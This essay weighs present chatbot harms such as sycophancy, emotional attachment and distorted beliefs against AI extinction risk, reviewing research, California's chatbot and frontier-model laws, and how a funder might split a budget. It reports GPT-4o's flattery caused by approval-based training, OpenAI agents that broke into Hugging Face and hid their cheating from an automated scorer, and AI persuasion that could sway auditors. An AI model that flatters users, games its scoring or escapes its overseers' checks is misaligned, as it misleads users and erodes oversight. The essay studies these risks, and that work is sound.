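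OpenAI thinks several changes together made GPT-4o sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and others involved more recent data and the model's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, so the thumbs-up data are only a probable cause.

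OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the sycophantic update. The new version did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked it, so the company released it even though some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. The trial shared a weakness with the training, since both treated users' approval as a sign of quality. A company that relies on approval for both is unlikely to discover that it has made a model too eager to please.

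### Warmth can change the answers

Training a model to sound warmer can make it more sycophantic, even without approval ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten responses and asked each one factual and medical questions before and after this training.

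The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of the popular myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models identify it as a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing an "interesting response".

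Training can damage a model in many ways, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models did about as well as the originals, and in some cases better. The warm models also kept most of their general ability, judging by standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest scored lower on one of them. So warmth itself, or something that went with it in the rewritten text, probably caused the damage. Written instructions to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

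Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who write warmly often soften the truth, so a model that learns warmth from human text may also learn to soften the truth. Or human raters may have rewarded warmth over accuracy during the models' earlier training, in which case approval did play a part. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The makers of the most popular chatbots may use more careful methods than the experiment did, though many small makers of companion apps probably don't.

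This finding changes the case against human-like chatbots. The experiments on trust found little sign that a friendly manner makes people accept more wrong answers, but if training for friendliness makes the answers worse, people will end up with more false beliefs even if they are no more trusting than before. Cheng and colleagues varied tone and content separately, and their results fit this account. A warm, human-like tone did not significantly affect whether people thought they were in the right, but siding with them had a large effect. Telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but not its influence on them.

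### Why flattery is a small case of misalignment

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but training made GPT-4o sycophantic. This is misalignment in the ordinary sense, and it resembles the reward hacking of the program that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing dry tomatoes. Unlike that toy program, GPT-4o was a product that people were relying on for personal advice.

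This supports the extinction argument's premise that AI goals can go wrong, but Thorstad's objection still applies, since the argument needs a very large mismatch and this one was modest. GPT-4o also did nothing to protect its new habit, and OpenAI removed it in about a day. Getting from this case to extinction requires assuming that similar training would give a much more capable system aims that it would defend, and that nobody would notice in time. It is reasonable to worry, for instance, that a system trained to win its evaluators' approval could learn to hide whatever they would dislike, but studies of flattery don't test this.

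One could argue that sycophancy isn't misalignment, because companies that sell subscriptions want to please their users. Cheng and colleagues think this gives developers little incentive to reduce sycophancy. OpenAI's quick reversal suggests that it didn't want this much flattery, but another company might. A chatbot that flattered people because its maker wanted it to would be aligned with its maker but bad for its users. In that case, better methods of getting AI to do what developers want would make the harm worse.

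The cause that the two concerns share here is the general difficulty of specifying what you want in a form that a machine can be trained on, rather than the use of approval ratings in particular. A model that no longer flattered users could still be dangerously misaligned. If a company stopped using approval ratings, its models could still learn to cheat on whatever other measures it used. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were trying to get a test score and had no user to please. Fixing one bad measure is useful practice for fixing the others, but they would each still need to be fixed.

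### Whether attachment makes a system harder to retire

The extinction argument also needs people to fail to stop a dangerous system, and affection is one possible reason for failing. GPT-4o provides the nearest thing to a test. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, some of them saying that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026, when users protested again. (They were defending the ordinary version, not the April update.)

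The campaign shows that attachment to an AI system can affect what a company does with it. Users wanted to keep a model that Adam Raine's parents blame for their son's death, and the company kept it available for about six months. The model did not scheme to bring this about. If a future system tried to stay in operation, many people might already be willing to argue for keeping it.

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because customers were unhappy, when the company seemed to have little to lose by keeping it. Nobody thought the model was about to escape human control. A company that believed its system might kill people would have a much stronger reason to ignore complaints. OpenAI did eventually retire the model. Some of the protesters may have wanted a familiar tool back, as people do when a company redesigns its software. Although the case is good evidence that users can delay a model's retirement,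 it is weak evidence that they could prevent one in an emergency.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

Attachment could also weaken people's judgement before any question of retirement comes up. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read and classify the conversations. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, those where the user left moral judgements to Claude, and those where the user left it important personal decisions.

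Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Milder cases were more frequent, and their frequency depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

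Claude misled people more often by confirming what they already believed than by inventing things, which was rare. People then built on the confirmation. In one group of conversations, users described being followed or watched, and Claude treated ordinary technical glitches as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In another, people asked for romantic messages word for word and to be told how many hours to wait before sending them. Some regretted it afterwards, and one typical comment was "it wasn't me".

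People gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, so a company that rewarded its model for such ratings during training would encourage these responses.

Among conversations with at least a moderate risk, Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm more often when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Colombatto and colleagues had found no such pattern when people answered questions about populations, but they suggested that emotional topics might be different. Sharma and colleagues' result is consistent with that suggestion. However, the same AI model rated both the attachment and the harm from the same transcript, so it may have been more likely to report harm if, for example, a user addressed Claude as "Master".

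The ratings are approximate. The researchers report that more than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but there were only four levels, so a "moderate" that should have been "mild" counts as a success. The researchers also think they missed some harm because a transcript can't show what people did after they closed the window. The risk appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, but the researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who rate conversations may have changed. *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a summary of the research, says that Claude's influence in personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

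None of this shows that people would fail to stop a dangerous AI. The users in the study were mostly deciding about partners and jobs, whereas engineers, executives or officials would decide whether to shut down an AI system. Software work had some of the lowest rates, but this may not be reassuring about the engineers, because the study looked for users who held distorted beliefs or let the AI make personal choices for them. An engineer who approves an AI's code without reading it might do neither.

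### Persuasion does not need affection

An AI system might not need people's affection to influence them if it could persuade them by argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI that was trying to change their minds, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further AI shifted it.

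| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children.

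The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention, but didn't test, the possibility that a misaligned system could persuade the people who audit it. Their participants were members of the public who discussed politics for about 15 minutes, whereas an auditor would have more time, colleagues to consult and access to logs. But auditors face more material than they can read, and may have to rely on an AI model to sift it, as Wijk and colleagues did after the Hugging Face attack.

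So the persuasion results support the claim in the extinction argument that AI is gaining abilities that confer power. They are much weaker evidence of a link between that argument and anthropomorphism, because if an AI persuades people by quickly producing many relevant claims, it can do so whether or not they think it has feelings.

An AI catastrophe could happen without a trusting user, just as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without anyone befriending them. Arguably, OpenAI's managers trusted their safeguards too much when they let the tests resume in July. That would be a real case of misplaced trust, and it may be the most important kind for preventing extinction. But the managers' trust was in a set of controls, and making ChatGPT less friendly would not have corrected it.

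### Many small harms or one catastrophe

The third link treats present harms as the early stages of an existential catastrophe, so it doesn't need a shared mechanism. Atoosa Kasirzadeh set it out in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The usual view concerns what she calls *decisive* risk, in which one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes the catastrophe. *Accumulative* risk comes from many smaller harms, usually called ethical or social, that build up until they pass a critical threshold.

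*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the process as a gradual weakening of society until a critical event sets off the disaster. Imagine a country where deepfakes have destroyed trust in the news, automation has put millions out of work and most hospitals depend on the same AI system. A cyberattack that the country could once have survived might now cause it to collapse. None of the earlier harms would have been enough alone, and a regulator who examined them one at a time might have judged each tolerable.

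*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the best-known account of how this could happen on a global scale. It argues that people could lose control of their future without a sudden leap in technology or a hostile AI. Companies now need workers and governments need taxpayers, so both have a reason to serve people's interests. As AI becomes better and cheaper at more kinds of work, companies and governments that rely on it will outcompete those that rely on people. People who are no longer needed will find it harder to influence the institutions around them, including when they want to reverse the process.

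Sharma and colleagues propose a way for today's chatbots to contribute. (Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.) They expect people who work with AI to outcompete those who don't, before AI competes with people directly. If the AI's output doesn't reflect what its users value, more and more important work will stop reflecting what anyone values. Their example is someone who cares about a forest but is short of time, and has an AI draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment fails to express her view, the council misses one opinion, but if the same happens with half the town, it may clear a forest that most people wanted to keep.

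The mechanism is plausible, but there is no evidence yet that it operates on any scale. *Who's in Charge?* counts individual conversations, and many separate harms don't necessarily accumulate. If people lose 3% of their influence over society each year and win back 1%, they will have lost half of it in about 34 years. If they win back 3%, they will lose almost nothing, even if newspapers report many separate incidents. The argument therefore depends on the rate of recovery as much as on the rate of harm.

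Some harms have already provoked a response. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, and nine states have sued it over harm to users. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A war, a recession or a public backlash could interrupt it, and the harms themselves might cause the backlash. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people can push back now because companies and governments still need them, and that this need will decline. Present evidence cannot settle the point, but economists could watch for early signs, such as whether governments become less responsive to voters as they rely less on taxing wages.

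### How far "existential" can stretch

A slow decline seems to count as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent. If humanity permanently lost control of its future over 40 years, its prospects would be no better than if it had lost control in an afternoon. The outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe would therefore qualify if it really were permanent. Some people will object that accumulative risk stretches the word "existential" too far. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, wrote that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". That definition seems too strict because it excludes even a permanent decline if it happens slowly.

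The objection is stronger when people apply the word "existential" to the contributing harms. A biased hiring program is unjust, and it might weaken trust in institutions a little, but that doesn't make it an existential risk. If it did, anything else that weakens society would be one too, including corruption and bad schools. Anyone who calls a present harm existential should be able to explain how it could lead to an irreversible loss.

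Some writers use "existential" for harms other than extinction. Sharma and colleagues cite the idea that people who let AI make their judgements and choose their actions could become mere "substrates" through which it lives, which they describe as a form of existential risk. In a 2023 essay for The Conversation, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits called AI an existential threat in a philosophical sense. He worried that people who leave decisions to algorithms, such as whom to hire or what to watch, will gradually lose the ability to make them, and he saw judgement as part of what makes us human.

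Eisikovits could be right about this loss of judgement, and overreliance on chatbots may well make it worse. It could even help bring about an accumulative catastrophe, since people with poor judgement would be worse at noticing one. But it isn't an existential catastrophe in the sense Hubinger and Coxon mean, because people who had forgotten how to choose a film or judge a job applicant would still be alive and could learn again.

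## Where the two concerns call for different action

Most of the measures that might have protected Adam Raine or stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have helped in only one of those cases, though a few would help in both. California has passed laws addressing each concern since 2025, and comparing them is a good way to identify the measures that serve both. Someone with a fixed budget still has to choose among the measures that address only one concern.

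### Protecting users

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that people use only for customer service, office work or similar purposes. Because of the word "only", the bill probably covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which some people use for spreadsheets and others for company.

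Under SB 243, a company must tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise be fooled. It can't offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

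The notice is probably the least useful of these measures. It helps people who have mistaken a program for a person, but Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was talking to a program. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a similar notice did not reduce the influence of an AI's advice.

In September 2026 California replaced SB 243's rules for minors with a much stricter law, SB 1119, which is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Most of its requirements take effect in July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Companies will have to establish how old their users are or treat everyone as a child. By default, a child's chatbot won't remember past conversations or send notifications, and the child can use it for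 no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day.

Adam's Law also comes closer than any earlier California law to requiring a less human-like design. Companies must take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious or has emotions, expressing romantic interest, or claiming a special understanding of the child. They must also try to stop it from discouraging a child from taking a health or safety worry to a suitable adult. Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT did something similar.

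Some of these rules have better evidence than others. The experiments on trust give little reason to think that stopping a chatbot from claiming to have feelings will make children believe fewer false answers, although it may make them less attached to it. The ban on excessive flattery is easier to defend, since chatbots that side with people do change those people's minds. But the law forbids praise that is "disproportionate to the context", so someone will have to judge how much praise is proportionate for, say, a nine-year-old's poem. The time limits are largely guesswork. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, less than a quarter of what the law allows.

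Companies can remove some harmful features without giving up companion chatbots. Freire and colleagues note that one companion app, Flourish, did not use the manipulative goodbye messages that researchers found in others, so those messages are a design choice.

It is harder to tell whether a crisis protocol works. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) notes that no existing benchmark tests companion apps and general-purpose chatbots under the same conditions, even though regulators in the United States and Europe are already studying the harm to children. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean that a chatbot attracts many people in distress or that the company is good at noticing them, and a low number is equally ambiguous.

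### Keeping control of AI systems

California's main law on loss of control is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, what they do when they find them, and how they secure their models against theft. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries matter because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in one of OpenAI's own tests, which a law covering only products on sale would not have covered.

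SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which covers harms far smaller than extinction. The term means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law does little to address concerns about military AI.

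The two kinds of law differ in who decides what is dangerous. Legislators could list things a chatbot shouldn't say to a child, because chatbots have allegedly said those things to children. Nobody has seen an AI system take over, so SB 53 lets each developer decide which capabilities to treat as dangerous. A developer could set that threshold high to suit itself. SB 53 forbids it from making materially false statements about whether it is following its own framework, but that rule doesn't test whether the threshold is sensible.

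SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Of the four kinds of incident, two require death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the attack qualifies, because the agents tried to disguise their cheating from an automated scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found little sign that they were trying to deceive people. Hugging Face announced the intrusion itself, but the next victim might not notice one.

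Many people who fear extinction want to pause AI development, which neither SB 53 nor Adam's Law would do. A pause would do little for today's users, because it would stop companies from building new systems but leave existing chatbots running. A badly drafted pause could even hurt them. For example, a ban on all further training would have blocked OpenAI's 2025 update, which, by the company's own measure, greatly improved how ChatGPT responded to people who showed signs of psychosis. A ban only on training more capable models could have allowed it.

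A pause on a particular product can protect users. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* reports that another law Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 bans companies for four years from making or selling toys with chatbots for children under 16. Such a ban is much easier than pausing frontier AI. If a toymaker in another country carries on, Californian children are no worse off than before, but a rival that ignored a pause on superintelligence could endanger everyone.

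### Measures that would help with both

| | SB 243 | Adam's Law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Companion chatbots | Companion chatbots, mainly those that children can use | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Main duties | Crisis protocol and notices | Age checks, safer default settings, risk assessments and audits | Published safety framework and risk assessments |
| Reports go to | Office of Suicide Prevention | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
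| Who can sue for breaches | Injured users | Public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents | Attorney General |

Incident reporting is the clearest example of a measure that serves both concerns, because in both cases the companies hold information that everyone else needs. Only OpenAI could count how many ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis, and no one else had seen the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. An outside office with reports from several companies might have recognised the pattern.

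In California, reports go to three different offices, as the table shows. Each has useful expertise, and people who know about suicide prevention may know nothing about cyberattacks. But a flattering chatbot and a cheating agent can both result from training on a bad measure of success, and no single office is likely to see both. California publishes the data it receives under SB 243 but exempts SB 53 incident reports from its public records law. There are good reasons to keep the details of an attack private, but the state could still publish the number of attacks.

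Reporting would also be more useful if it covered more than disasters, since it could otherwise miss the events that people on each side would most want to hear about. SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, so a company whose chatbot contributed to 51 separate suicides would not have caused a catastrophe under the law. A company whose agents escaped and hurt nobody might have nothing to report either.

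SB 53's whistleblower protection has a similar gap. It covers employees who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. An employee who discovered that a chatbot was encouraging vulnerable users to harm themselves, one at a time, would probably have to rely on other laws for protection. Legislators could extend SB 53 to cover that employee without weakening its protection for anyone else.

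Independent audits could also serve both concerns. Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, set rules for people who check whether AI companies comply with state law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." From 2029, auditors will have to register with the state, and they can't audit their own earlier work or a company in which they have a financial interest. The same register should cover auditors of chatbots' safeguards for children and auditors of frontier developers' safety frameworks.

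These two laws don't require audits, although Adam's Law does. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an audit can help a company reduce its legal liability. That gives companies a reason to hire auditors, but also to prefer lenient ones. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the state to bring some of their deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing independent evaluators inside frontier AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch". The evaluators might notice either kind of problem, but the kill switch is almost entirely a remedy for loss of control.

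Liability is attractive because legislators don't have to predict what will go wrong. If a company has to pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to look for dangers that nobody has written a rule about. The lawsuits over ChatGPT already put this pressure on OpenAI, and another company could seek damages if escaped agents attacked its servers.

Liability can't deal with extinction directly, because nobody would survive to sue. It can help indirectly if the poor monitoring that allows a small escape would also allow a large one. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so it stands to lose no more from an accident ten times worse than one that would already bankrupt it. For the largest risks, liability can only supplement rules that apply before the harm occurs.

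### Whether one kind of law delays the other

California's legislators had time for both kinds of AI law. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and SB 243 two weeks later. In 2026 he signed the two auditing laws on 9 September and Adam's Law the next day.

Newsom has also vetoed a strict bill on each concern. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, and criticised its reliance on model size, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. In 2025 he vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from everyone under 18 unless companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Hours earlier, he had signed a law that requires chatbots to remind users they aren't human, according to CBS News' *Newsom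 signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. In each case a different bill on the same subject became law a year later. The Los Angeles Times says he has turned down online safety bills that he considered too restrictive or premature, reasons unrelated to how much attention catastrophic risk was getting.

The closest thing to delay involved two measures of the same kind. An analysis for the California Assembly records that TechNet, a trade group, raised concerns about Adam's Law partly because it overlapped with SB 243. A modest law can give opponents an argument against a stronger one. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly warned that governments might stop at parental controls.

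This evidence comes from one state with an unusually active legislature, and it can't include bills that nobody had time to write. It is also weak evidence of what companies want. OpenAI supported the auditing laws on the day their signing was announced and Adam's Law on the day Newsom signed it, but a company gives up very little by supporting a bill that is about to become law.

### A calculation of expected deaths

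If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected death toll is 80 million. No plausible estimate of deaths linked to chatbots comes close, so it may seem that nearly all the money should go towards preventing extinction.

But a funder can't tell from the size of a problem how much good her money will do. Suppose she has $10 million, and spending it on better crisis protocols would save 1,000 lives. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The table compares this with spending the money on preventing extinction, for different reductions in the 1% risk.

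| Reduction in the 1% risk | Remaining risk | Expected lives saved | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part in 1,000 | 0.999% | 80,000 | Preventing extinction |
| One part in 10,000 | 0.9999% | 8,000 | Preventing extinction |
| One part in 80,000 | 0.9999875% | 1,000 | Equal |
| One part in 1 million | 0.999999% | 80 | Crisis protocols |

The ranking reverses when the proportional reduction in extinction risk crosses one part in 80,000. If the original risk were 0.01% instead of 1%, the threshold would be one part in 800. If the risk were 1% but the crisis protocols would save only ten lives, it would be one part in 8 million.

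Doubting that the extinction work will succeed may not be enough to change the result. If the funder thinks it has a one in ten chance of cutting the risk by one part in 1,000, and will otherwise achieve nothing, it still saves 8,000 expected lives. The crisis protocols do better only if she puts its chance of success below one in 80.

She should also consider whether the work could make things worse. If it is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however terrible extinction would be. This is a realistic worry. Coxon complains that people at Anthropic understand the danger and are adding to it by racing.

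The calculation counts only deaths, so it gives no weight to a delusion or a lonely year that someone survives. It also ignores future people. Thorstad notes that many longtermists, who consider improving the long-term future a key moral priority, stress the danger of extinction because it would prevent those people from existing. If the funder counted 8 trillion future people, the ranking would reverse at about one part in 80 million, and preventing extinction would almost always rank higher.

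Thorstad points out that doubts about extinction risk also make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. A funder who decides against extinction research may therefore find that one of these causes is a better use of her money than crisis protocols for chatbots.

### Three objections to the calculation

First, no experiment can show whether a grant cut the risk of extinction by one part in 1,000 or one part in a million, and where the money goes in the table depends on that difference. A randomised release, by contrast, could show whether a crisis protocol works. The funder could choose projects with results she can check, such as a monitoring system that catches more cheating agents, but she would still have to guess how much safer the system made humanity.

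People who accept such guesses also face the problem that tiny chances of enormous benefits can outweigh everything else. Suppose somebody asks for $10 million for a project and claims only a one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction. If the funder counts the 8 billion people now alive, the project would save 80 lives in expectation, and she should prefer the crisis protocols. If she counts 8 trillion future people, it would save 80,000, and she should pay. Almost any scheme could then win her money, because she couldn't show that its chance of success was below one in 100 million.

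Even if the chance of an AI disaster is 10%, one grant could change it by only a minute amount. So Price's reply, that the probabilities people give for a disaster are far from tiny, doesn't help here. The funder could ignore any chance below some threshold, but if 10,000 funders each ignored a reduction of one part in 20,000, together they might miss an opportunity to halve the risk.

A third objection is that people have duties that don't depend on adding up expected deaths. A lifeguard shouldn't leave a drowning child to attend a meeting about flood defences, even if the meeting might save more lives. Similarly, a company that knows its chatbot is harming particular teenagers has a duty to them that it doesn't have to humanity in general, because it made the product they are using. It can't fulfil that duty by funding research on superintelligence.

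This objection is persuasive for companies and courts but less so for governments and charities, which regularly spend money to protect people they can't identify, such as the drivers saved by crash barriers. Extinction would also kill identifiable people, including the teenagers whom the chatbot laws protect. So a duty to people already being harmed is a good reason to help them first when the harm is clear and the remedy is affordable, but it can't justify ignoring a serious danger to everyone.

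### What "AI safety" should cover

Some people hope to make the choice easier by treating both concerns as parts of one field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They contrast this with the common view that the field mainly concerns catastrophes from future systems, and with the view that it is a branch of safety engineering. The safety engineering view would exclude most philosophical work on whether AI will seek power.

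Their first argument is that the broad definition fits what safety researchers already do. Most technical research uses present systems, because only those are available, and much of it applies to both small and large harms. For example, a language model's training data can lead it to produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb. If only research on future catastrophes counted as safety research, whether a study of how to control present models qualified would depend on whether it included a paragraph about superintelligence.

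Harding and Kirk-Giannini's second argument, drawn from their thought experiment, is that in practice a narrow definition of AI safety would sideline work on present harms. They therefore want researchers on both kinds of harm to share conferences and funding, and they think AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh also argue for a broad definition in *AI safety for everyone*. They worry that tying safety too closely to extinction will make people who don't believe the predictions resist safety measures. The auditing laws, for example, could be lost this way, even though they could be useful to someone who thinks extinction is impossible.

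One objection to the broad definition is that it could take resources away from preventing extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would no longer come first automatically, but would still come first if it did more to reduce harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it would not reduce harm more.

This reply is fair, but it requires the calculation that the funder couldn't complete. Everyone agrees that the best projects should come first, but a broad field would have to compare a crisis protocol with a study of deceptive AI, and its members would be tempted to favour whichever had measurable results. Harms to present users can be measured, and their victims can complain. A separate field with its own budget protects work on dangers for which neither is true, but it also protects that work from deserved criticism. Its funders have to decide which effect matters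 more.

Even the broad definition of AI safety leaves out part of what critics of the industry want. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think accountability work aims mainly at justice, so it counts as AI safety only to the extent that it also prevents harm. If Adam Raine's parents win their case, a large award might make chatbots safer, but safety isn't the only reason a court should grant it.

### Proposals for common ground

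Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that it was a mistake to split the debate into near-term and long-term camps, and that the connections between the two deserved more attention. Incident reporting and independent audits support their view, because they address both concerns and legislators can act on them now. But two-hour limits for children and a kill switch for frontier models each address only one concern, since the limits would not stop escaped agents and the kill switch would not help a lonely user.

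Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), accept that people will keep disagreeing about how likely each risk is. They recommend separating the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics of risk, and fear that nobody will manage either kind of risk if the two sides can't talk productively. Their distinction would have improved the quarrel of September 2026, in which many people answered a question about risk, whether an AI could escape control, with their opinion on a political one, whether Coxon's warning helped Anthropic's share price.

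Neither proposal includes a way to divide a fixed budget. A state agency with ten inspectors, for example, could assign four to work that serves both concerns, such as reading incident reports and checking auditors, which should satisfy both sides. It would then have to divide the other six between companion chatbots and frontier models, and people who had agreed on everything up to that point could still disagree about the split.

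The agency could require each team to predict what it will find, so that evidence can influence at least some of the budget despite the disagreement. If the inspectors of frontier models predict unreported escapes and find none in two years, that would be a reason to move some of them to chatbots, provided they had enough access to detect any escapes. If the inspectors of chatbots find that companies are meeting the crisis standards, some of them could move to frontier models. These findings wouldn't establish the probability of extinction.
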